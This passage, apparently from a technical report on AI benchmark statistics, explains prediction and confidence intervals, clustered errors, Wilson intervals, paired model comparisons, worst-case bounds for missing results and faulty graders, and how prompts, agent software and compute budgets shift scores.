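| 3 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Very many | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Someone comparing two models' average performance on a fixed test needs a confidence interval for each mean. Someone who reruns a published test once to check the score needs a prediction interval. A company that wants nearly every future run to stay within set limits needs a tolerance interval. All three apply to further runs on the same tasks under the same conditions.

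In MARCA, GPT-5.2 scored 83.7 ± 6.2% over three runs in one English setting. The prediction interval for the next run is 53% to 115%, much wider than the 71% to 96% found by doubling the standard deviation. The impossible upper end suggests that three runs are too few to predict the next score usefully. If the model's true standard deviation were the 3.6 points obtained from all 56 figures, the interval would be about 75% to 92%.

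*ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and scheduling problems, also has few runs but interprets them more cautiously. It presents the standard deviations across three runs as descriptions of those runs and states explicitly that they are not confidence intervals.

### The coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, usually written as a percentage. Karl Pearson introduced it in the 1890s in the series *Mathematical Contributions to the Theory of Evolution*. The textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* presents it as a simple way to allow for the influence of size. A standard deviation of two centimetres in body length is large for mice but negligible for elephants, and dividing by the mean makes the two comparable.

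The coefficient of variation is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, where zero means none of the quantity. Costs have a true zero, so converting dollars to cents leaves the coefficient unchanged. Because the Celsius scale lacks one, a mean of 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C gives 10%, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit have a mean of 68 °F and a standard deviation of 3.6 °F, which gives 5.3%.

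The coefficient of variation also requires a mean well away from zero, because near zero a small change in the mean causes a large change in the ratio. Suppose a new model beats an old one by an average of 1 point over several runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The coefficient of variation is 200%. If a few more runs lower the average gain to 0.5 points and the standard deviation stays at 2 points, the coefficient doubles to 400%.

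#### Why it fails on percentages

A success rate of 70% appears to meet both conditions, but so does the failure rate of 30%, which contains the same information. In the running example, both rates have a standard error of 3.24 points. That is 3.24/70 = 4.6% of the success rate and 3.24/30 = 10.8% of the failure rate, and there is no basis in the data for choosing one percentage over the other.

The gap widens as models improve. The table applies the same calculation to other scores on 200 tasks.

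| Success rate | Standard error (points) | Relative to success rate | Relative to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 3.2 | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.4% | 21.2% |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.7% | 70.4% |

Which of two models has the more precise score can even depend on whether the coefficient of variation is calculated from success rates or failure rates. The model at 90% has a more precise score than the model at 70% relative to its success rate, but a less precise one relative to its failure rate. A relative figure is also easy to misread, since "70% ± 4.6%" looks like a range of 65.4% to 74.6%. Evaluators can avoid both problems by giving the spread of a percentage score in percentage points.

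Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task five times and divide the variance of the right-or-wrong outcomes by 0.25, the largest variance such outcomes can have. Their consistency score for a task with success rate p is 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)², which stays the same if successes and failures are swapped. For tests whose scores use different units, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) divides the spread by a fixed distance on each task's scale, measured from the score of a trivial solution. Unlike the divisor in the coefficient of variation, neither of these depends on the model's average score.

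#### Where it still helps

The coefficient of variation works well for costs, completion times and other quantities that have a true zero and no natural opposite. Rabanser and colleagues used it for the money, time and software calls that an agent spends on a task, and found that resource use often varied greatly between runs. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports that three runs of a proof-writing agent cost $969.80 on average, with a standard deviation of $89.50 and thus a coefficient of variation of 9.2%, although the agent solved the same problems each time.

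Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use both measures in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*. They ran four agent setups three times on each of two tests, and report the standard deviation of success rates (0.9 to 4.0 percentage points) and the coefficient of variation of costs (2.4% to 8.4%). On one test, the most expensive setup cost about $1.03 per task and the cheapest about $0.13. Their standard deviations were about 4 cents and 0.4 cents, a tenfold difference that mostly reflects price. Their coefficients of variation were much closer, at 4.1% and 2.8%.

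A coefficient of variation from three runs is no more reliable than the standard deviation it is calculated from. Hu and colleagues put the relative error of a three-run standard deviation at about 52%, but they treat the standard deviation as exact when they use a threshold of 1.90 standard deviations to judge whether a cost change in a single run is more than noise. Using the t distribution would raise the threshold to about 3.4 standard deviations. Their largest saving, 41.7%, is well above both thresholds, but their smallest, 7.9%, falls between the original threshold of 5.1% and the stricter one of 9.1%.

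Costs and times can also be strongly skewed, with a few runs far above the rest. If the coefficient of variation is above 50%, the mean minus two standard deviations is negative, which is impossible for a cost or a duration. The evaluator should then report percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th, if there are enough runs to estimate them.

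## Confidence intervals for evaluation scores

The standard deviation across runs measures how much a score varies on one set of tasks. Evaluators who want to know how a model would do on other tasks of the same kind usually calculate a confidence interval. They decide which tasks the interval applies to, choose a statistical model of how results vary, calculate the limits, and check whether intervals produced this way contain the true score at the stated rate.

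The usual starting point is Miller's formula for independent tasks, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Its intervals are too narrow if the tasks are related, or if there are few tasks and the model solves nearly all of them. They are too wide if the evaluator cares only about the tasks in the test.

### The tasks in the test, or others like them

Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the tasks in the test, and generalized accuracy is its accuracy on all similar tasks. An interval for benchmark accuracy should be narrower because the tasks are fixed, so the score can change only if the model's answers to the same tasks vary. For the earlier model with an even chance on 80 of the 200 tasks, variation in answers contributes a variance of 0.10 per task and differences between tasks contribute 0.11. With K answers per task, the standard error is √((0.10/K) / 200) for benchmark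 accuracy and √((0.11 + 0.10/K) / 200) for generalized accuracy.

The table gives the resulting 95% intervals, in points on either side of the score.

| Answers per task | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy | All answers treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 4.4 | ± 6.4 | ± 6.4 |
| 4 | ± 2.2 | ± 5.1 | ± 3.2 |
| 16 | ± 1.1 | ± 4.7 | ± 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ± 4.6 | 0 |

The last column shows the interval that results from counting 16 answers to one task as if they were answers to 16 different tasks, a mistake Miller warns against. It is only a third as wide as an interval for generalized accuracy should be.

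Lowering the sampling temperature can shift variance from changing answers to differences between questions without reducing the total. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and variation in the model's answers to the same question adds 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets half of the questions right every time and the other half wrong. The variance from changing answers disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total is unchanged, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce any of it. Wang found a similar pattern when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Differences between questions dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and changing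 answers at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

These calculations assume that answers vary independently. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that repeated evaluations often vary more than this assumption predicts, especially when the model works as an agent. They found that adding a parameter for the excess variation markedly improved the fit on a mathematics competition and a test of tool use.

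NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), compares several ways of calculating the intervals, using tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the simple formula gave intervals for benchmark accuracy that were much too wide. For generalized accuracy, the simple formula was valid, but averaging several answers per question gave narrower intervals, and a generalized linear mixed model gave the narrowest. All three methods produced similar estimates of accuracy.

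In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question,

where p is the chance of a correct answer. It treats the difficulties as random draws from one distribution, typically a normal one, and the answers as independent once ability and difficulty are fixed. It also assumes that a question that is harder than average for one model is equally so for the others.

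NIST says that the mixed model is more precise when it is well specified, and that evaluators can partly check whether it is. The GPQA Diamond results give them reason to check, because chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, so a single bell curve for all subjects might fit poorly. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. An evaluator who has not checked the fit is safer using the wider interval from averaged answers.

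The population may also include subjects or languages that are not in the test. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, had four language models answer questions in several languages. Each model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points between languages. Within a language, different questions and different answers together typically contributed only 0.7 to 1.5 points. Such a test would therefore predict performance in other languages more precisely if it included more languages, while adding questions in the same languages would help very little.

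### Tasks that come in groups

Many tests ask several questions about one text or include several variants of one problem. A model that misunderstands the text is likely to get several answers wrong at once, so the results are not independent. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error,

√(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If results within a group are unrelated, the products cancel on average and the correction disappears. If they rise and fall together, most products are positive.

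Suppose that the 200 tasks in the running example are five questions on each of 40 documents, and that the model gets either all five right or all five wrong. It has then solved 28 documents out of 40, and the standard error is √(0.21/40) = 7.2 points instead of 3.2. For the cases in between, there is a shortcut. If groups have m questions each and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, then the variance of the score grows by a factor of

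1 + (m − 1)ρ,

because each result adds its own variance and also varies together with m − 1 others. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. With five questions per document, a correlation of 0.1 widens the interval from ± 6.4 to ± 7.5 points, and a correlation of 0.5 widens it to ± 11.0.

Miller compared the two standard errors on real results from Anthropic's models:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
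|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in 10 languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP's standard error triples because each passage has about 16 questions and results within a passage are strongly correlated. This tripling implies a design effect of about nine, which corresponds to a correlation of around 0.5 if the passages have equal numbers of questions. The 9,622 questions are therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage and a much weaker correlation, so its standard error increases only slightly.

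The clustered standard error is unreliable when there are few groups, because the evaluator has to use those few to estimate how much groups differ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) demonstrated this with GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test in which each template generates many variants of one problem. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but they contained the score for the whole pool 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

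Qiu also tried resampling whole templates, which takes the grouping into account, but with ten templates the coverage was still only 85%. Estimating the correlation from earlier results on other questions worked better. This gave ρ = 0.74, and hence a widening factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77. The wider intervals had a coverage of 93% to 98%, but for pass@16, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, coverage fell to 76% with ten templates.

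Grouping matters less when groups resemble each other. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical correlation between tasks from the same software repository was only about 0.04. But drawing 40 tasks from two repositories rather than the whole test still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Readers therefore need to know both the number of groups and the number of tasks, and Miller recommends reporting both.

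### Small tests and scores near 100%

The simple formula estimates the standard error from the observed score. If a model solves all 20 tasks in a test, the estimate is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show intervals like this for a real 20-question test of tool use, along with others that extend above 100%. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, on which the formula relies.)

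They also measured coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0% to 100%, and for each rate generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated tests. The simple 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 95% of the time at every size. Even with 100 questions, they contained it only 92.5% of the time.

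That shortfall comes mostly from very high and very low success rates. With 100 tasks, the exact coverage is 95% when the true rate is 70%, but only 88% when the true rate is 95%. With 20 tasks and a true rate of 95%, coverage is 64%, mainly because the model solves all 20 tasks more than a third of the time and the interval then shrinks to a point.

For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true rate θ for which the observed score p would be no more than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error calculated from θ instead of p:

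|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Solving this for θ gives the limits

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Suppose a model solves 19 of 20 tasks. If its true rate were 76.4%, the standard error would be 9.5 points, and the observed 95% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. That makes 76.4% the lower limit of the confidence interval. The upper limit is 99.1%, where the standard error is 2.1 points.

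The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely. After s successes in n tasks, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. The two methods give almost the same limits:

| Result | Simple formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 of 200 | 63.6% to 76.4% | 63.3% to 75.9% | 63.3% to 75.9% |
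| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

For a score of 19 out of 20, the simple formula gives an upper limit above 100%, which is easy to spot as an error. The lower limit is more misleading, because it makes a true rate of 80% look implausible when the data are compatible with it.

The Wilson interval is also an approximation. With 20 tasks and a true rate of 95%, its coverage is about 92%, far better than 64% but still below the nominal 95%. Other methods guarantee at least 95% coverage for every true rate, but their intervals are usually wider.

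Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions and comparisons between models. In small tests with grouped questions, even the clustered version of the simple formula had too little coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had correct coverage. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a Bayesian framework called HiBayES for similar reasons. However, the simulations favour the Bayesian methods, because a Bayesian analysis has correct coverage on average by construction when the true rates come from the distribution it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also simulated true rates from other distributions, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the simple ones and often did better.

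Switching to the Wilson interval has no downside, but for a test like the running example it moves the limits by at most half a point. Having five related questions per document can widen the interval by several points on each side.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model solves 150 of the same 200 tasks. Its interval is 69.0% to 81.0%, which overlaps with the first model's 63.6% to 76.4%. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.24² + 3.06²) = 4.5 points, and the difference would be 5 ± 8.7 points, a range that includes zero.

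But the models took the same test, so the evaluator can compare them task by task. Suppose the second model alone solves 15 tasks and the first alone solves 5. On the other 180 tasks, the difference is zero. The variance of the differences is 20/200 − 0.05² = 0.0975, and the standard error is √(0.0975/200) = 2.2 points. The difference is now 5 ± 4.3 points, an interval that excludes zero even though the two models' own intervals overlap.

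The gain depends on whether both models find the same tasks difficult. If they disagreed on 70 tasks, with 40 going to the second model and 30 to the first, the difference would be 5 ± 8.2 points. Miller expresses the relationship as

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' task scores. It is 0.76 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. For grouped tasks, the evaluator applies the clustered formula to the differences.

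Wang made such paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings. The standard error of the difference was usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. In the running example, this rule of thumb gives 3.2 points, so two models would have to differ by about 6.4 points for a 95% interval to exclude zero. With separate tests, they would have to differ by about 9 points.

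Wang also found that variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more to the uncertainty of a paired comparison than differences between questions, because much of a question's difficulty is common to both models and cancels out. Averaging many answers per question therefore helps more in paired comparisons than for single scores. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models scoring about 50% would have to differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures are not corrected for related questions.

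With enough averaging, even a tiny difference in scores becomes statistically significant, but it may not matter in practice. Wang gives the example of two models, one that is right 60% of the time on every question and one that is right 90% of the time. If users can ask repeatedly and take the most common answer, both models can reach 100%.

Before running a test, evaluators can estimate the smallest difference it is likely to detect. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions, the number in GPQA Diamond. If each model answers every question once, the true difference must be at least 13.2 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ten answers per question reduce this minimum to 7.5 points, but under the same assumptions unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6. In another example, which assumes no variation in the answers, detecting a difference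 of 3 points requires 969 questions.

### Reporting rules and practice

Developers often publish test results in model reports, also called system cards, when they release a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for how these reports should describe tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its checklist includes the number of test items, representative statistics such as the mean and maximum score, measures of uncertainty, and the number of runs. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a poor test can still comply.

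In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2, draft voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, builds on this draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network recommends several trials per item and, where possible, a power analysis to choose the number of items. It also recommends reporting results with "appropriate uncertainty quantification", such as standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian credible intervals.

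This wording leaves unclear whether the uncertainty should include the choice of tasks, which can greatly change the width of the interval. As a rule of thumb, the network's guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings, and only the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. This prevents evaluators from tuning the prompt to the questions that determine the score, but it also makes the score less precise. With 200 tasks, only 40 to 60 would remain for the final test, and a score of 70% would have an interval of about ± 12 to 14 points. However, the guidance says that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage.

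*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for the same network by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is more specific. It proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and says that they should describe performance on similar questions. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the interval is 74% to 89%. This is the Wilson interval, whereas the simple formula would give 76% to 90%.

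If someone repeated the test with different questions, the new score would land inside this interval only about five times in six, because the second test would have its own sampling error. ISED is therefore not quite right to describe the interval as the range of scores to expect from such a repeat. ISED correctly concludes that a model with 87 correct answers may be no better than one with 83, but it bases this on overlapping intervals, which are not a reliable test, as the paired example above shows. Even if the model with 87 correct answers solved everything the other did and four more questions, chance alone would produce a split at least as one-sided as 4 to 0 one time in eight.

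Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models included confidence intervals, but some of them misstated the uncertainty. Miller points out that the report used the formula for right-or-wrong answers even for tests with partial credit. Partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same mean, so those intervals were too wide. For reading tests with several questions per passage, the intervals were probably too narrow, because the report did not correct for the grouping of questions. Wang adds that the report did not use paired comparisons, so its intervals were unnecessarily wide for judging which model was better. Bowyer and colleagues note that it gave no intervals for measures that are not simple averages.

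Wang also criticizes Terminal-Bench, a test of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

According to McCaslin and colleagues, many companies often omit key quantitative details of their evaluations. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review of the research, concludes that the statistical tools already exist but are adopted unevenly. Reporting the essentials takes little space. If the 200 tasks in the running example were five questions on each of 40 documents, with a correlation of 0.5 within documents, the entry could read: "70% (140 of 200 questions on 40 documents, one answer each; 95% confidence interval for similar documents 59% to 81%, clustered by document)."

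## Worst-case bounds from missing results, wrong labels and changed test conditions

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which tasks are included in a test. It assumes that the evaluator has a correct verdict on every task and used the test conditions that matter. When some verdicts are missing or wrong, the evaluator can often calculate a worst-case bound instead, but usually can't do so for changes in the prompt, the software or the computing budget.

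### Missing results

Suppose the test software crashed on 10 of the 200 tasks in the running example, and the model solved 133 of the other 190, or 70%. If the model would have failed all ten missing tasks, its score on the full test would be 133 out of 200, or 66.5%. If it would have solved them all, its score would be 143 out of 200, or 71.5%. The full score has to lie between these limits, whatever caused the crashes.

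The economist Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the general form of this bound. If p is the success rate on the scored tasks and m is the share of tasks without a score, then

success rate on all tasks = (1 − m) × p + m × success rate on the missing tasks.

If a share m of the tasks crashed and the success rate on the rest is p, the success rate on the crashed tasks is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1. The success rate on all tasks is therefore at least (1 − m)p and at most (1 − m)p + m. The width of the bound is m, here 5 percentage points, and a larger test with the same share of crashes has an equally wide bound.

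Evaluators often drop the missing tasks and report 70%, which assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. Manski points out that data cannot refute such an assumption, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed. The assumption is plausible if a random network fault caused the crashes, but less so if the longest tasks were the ones that crashed. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. An evaluator can also make a weaker assumption that still narrows the worst-case bounds. For example, one who is confident that the model would have solved between five and nine of the ten missing tasks can report 69% to 71%.

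Statistical agencies face the same choice when people don't answer a survey. In *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, Manski (2016) observes that they normally assume nonresponse is random once they have adjusted for known characteristics, and he reviews intervals that avoid this assumption.

The bound of 66.5% to 71.5% applies only to these 200 tasks. To generalize to similar tasks, the evaluator also has to allow for sampling error. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the lower limit and adding 1.96 to the upper limit gives 60.0% to 77.8%.

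OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% and the earlier model o3 scored 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task test of fixing software bugs. Both scores omit 23 tasks whose solutions did not pass reliably on the company's infrastructure. With m = 23/500, the bounds for the full test are 71.5% to 76.1% for GPT-5 and 65.9% to 70.5% for o3. These ranges don't overlap, so the missing tasks could not have put o3 ahead in these runs.

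The comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 is less secure. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news article, reported that GPT-5 had outperformed this model, which scored 74.5%. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Anthropic had by then begun to use all 500 tasks. GPT-5 would have needed to solve 16 of the 23 omitted tasks to stay ahead. At its usual success rate it would have solved about 17, so its lead depends on the omitted tasks being no harder for it than the others.

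OpenAI published the list of omitted tasks, so anyone with suitable infrastructure can run them and replace the assumption with data. Small gaps matter more as scores approach 100%. By September 2026, the top three models in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking scored between 96.2% and 97.0%, a difference of four tasks on a 500-task test.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

The earlier range of 64% to 76%, for a grader with at most 12 wrong verdicts out of 200, is one case of a general bound. Let q be the share of tasks marked as solved, and suppose at most a share λ of all verdicts is wrong. If a is the share of tasks that the model failed but the grader passed, and b is the share that it solved but the grader rejected, then

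true success rate = q − a + b, with a + b ≤ λ.

The rate is lowest when every error is a wrong pass and highest when every error is a wrong rejection. It therefore lies between q − λ and q + λ, and cannot fall below 0 or exceed 1. In *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, Horowitz and Manski (1992) prove that no narrower bound is possible without further information.

If at most 5% of verdicts are wrong, the 140 solved tasks in the running example give a bound of 65% to 75%. This is twice as wide as the bound for 5% missing results, because the evaluator doesn't know which verdicts are wrong.

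Information about the errors can narrow the bound. If the grader's only errors are rejections of correct solutions, the true rate lies between 70% and 75%. Horowitz and Manski also consider errors that are equally likely whether or not the model solved the task. The other 190 verdicts are then representative of the whole test. Between 130 and 140 of them are passes, so the true rate lies between 68.4% and 73.7%. A test that is too strict violates this assumption because it can only misjudge correct solutions.

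These bounds are often too wide to rank two models. Suppose a second model passes 150 of the same 200 tasks, which puts it 5 percentage points ahead of the first. If five of the first model's failures and five of the second's passes were mislabeled, both models would have 145 passes after correction. In general, the ranking is secure only if the lead is larger than 2λ, so a 5-point lead is secure only if the error rate is below 2.5%.

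Audits have found far more errors than that in popular benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. One task's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned.

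OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole test. The flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, but this is not an upper limit, because the audit did not cover the other 362. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, because models tend to pass them.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and human reviewers judged 249 of them (34.1% of the benchmark) to be broken. Some tasks had tests that rejected valid solutions, while others had tests that let incomplete ones pass. The best score was 80.3%. If any verdict on a broken task could be wrong and all other verdicts were right, the bounds would be 46.2% and 100%, too wide to be of much use. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, reviewers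 most often chose inadequate tests as the main problem. If only those tasks could have passed a wrong solution, the lower bound would rise to 70.9%.

A bound on label errors doesn't account for solutions that a model has seen in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their official fixes. The verdict on a remembered fix can be correct, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new bug.

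### AI graders

Evaluators often use a language model to grade answers that a simple program cannot check, but these graders make mistakes too. For one test of instruction following, OpenAI replaced the default grader, GPT-4o, because it frequently misjudged answers.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes the resulting bias with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If θ is the true success rate, the expected score is

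θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives a standard correction:

θ = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, a score of 70% corresponds to a true rate of 0.50/0.75 = 66.7%. The evaluator has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have checked, which adds uncertainty. Dividing by 0.75 magnifies any error in the score by a third, and dividing by 0.3 would magnify it more than threefold.

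Corrected scores can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose the two models' true rates are 70% and 75%, but the grader accepts only 85% of the second model's correct answers because of their style. The expected scores are 72.5% and 68.8%, so the better model appears worse. If the evaluator corrects both scores using the grader's error rates on the first model, the results are 70% and 65%, and the false gap grows from 3.8 to 5 points.

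Fiedler found such a reversal in real data from biology questions on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. For one grader, the denominator was 0.09 with answers from one model and 0.38 with answers from the other. Having people check a sample of answers from each model would reveal such a difference, but it takes more work.

#### Why more tasks do not help

If a grader consistently scores a model too high or too low, adding tasks does not remove that error from the average. Suppose a model's true rate is 67%, and a lenient grader raises the expected score to 70%. With 200 tasks, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate in about 85% of repeated tests. With 3,200 tasks, the interval is a quarter as wide and contains the true rate in only about 4% of repeated tests. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows the same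 decline in coverage with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much graders disagree about particular systems. Nine AI graders made 350,000 judgments of answers from several dozen combinations of model and prompt, on a scale from 0 to 5. The variance of a comparison includes the term

variance from grader–system disagreement / number of graders.

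This term doesn't depend on the number of tasks. With one grader and 30 tasks, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the test, before the difference was distinguishable from noise. With unlimited tasks, they would still have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points. The median of 60 improvements Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points.

The nine graders included one that Anand had chosen for being weak and one outdated model, so a panel of good current graders should disagree less. When graders compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each separately, their disagreement about systems nearly disappeared. But in these comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, a systematic error that evaluators can balance out by presenting every pair in both orders.

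Messing used 141 answers from four models to look for the main sources of variance in AILuminate, a safety test. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much would reduce it by only another 5%.

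Analysts also choose which graders to include, how to word their instructions and how to count the results. Messing cites a re-evaluation of research that used language models to label data. For 31% of the hypotheses, some choices of model and prompt led to wrong conclusions. Readers often can't check for such effects. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, at most one in five stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

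### Prompts, agent software and providers

Epoch AI varied several test conditions while keeping the model and the test the same. The table also includes the number of providers and the range of their scores, both of which The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* took from Epoch AI's charts.

| What changed | Model | Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
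| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss | GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80% |
| Agent software | GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Agent software | Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Provider (15 tried) | GLM-4.6 | GPQA Diamond | Below 40% to about 80% |

The differences between prompts were not statistically significant and were similar in size to the differences between repeated runs with the same settings. The agent software, which gives the model its tools and manages its work, had a much larger effect.

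Much of the spread in scores between providers, the companies whose servers run the model, came from technical faults such as refused requests and cut-off answers. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. This made sense for comparing providers, but someone measuring the model's knowledge should treat refused requests as missing results. For its regular benchmark scores, Epoch AI normally makes sure no such errors remain.

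Question wording can affect scores more than Epoch AI's prompt comparison suggests. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, tested seven small open models on eight kinds of tasks, using the original wording and many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the average over rewordings. The difference reached 15 points, and its direction varied from model to model.

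The lowest and highest scores in such experiments describe only the settings that were tried, so they are not a worst-case bound. Epoch AI's scores in the table range from 74% to 80%, but another prompt could give 70% or 84%. Suppose someone tests n settings drawn at random from a large collection, then tests one more. The new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so the chance that it falls outside the earlier range is 2/(n + 1). That is 50% after three settings and 12.5% after 15. Real settings are not drawn at random. Developers design new agent software to beat existing software, so later scores are likely to fall above the old range.

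### Larger budgets and the missing ceiling

The computing budget limits how long a model can work on a task. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AISI, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with much larger budgets than usual. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, could also submit more than one answer. The table shows how much the average score rose from the typical budget to the largest one tested.

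| Test | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
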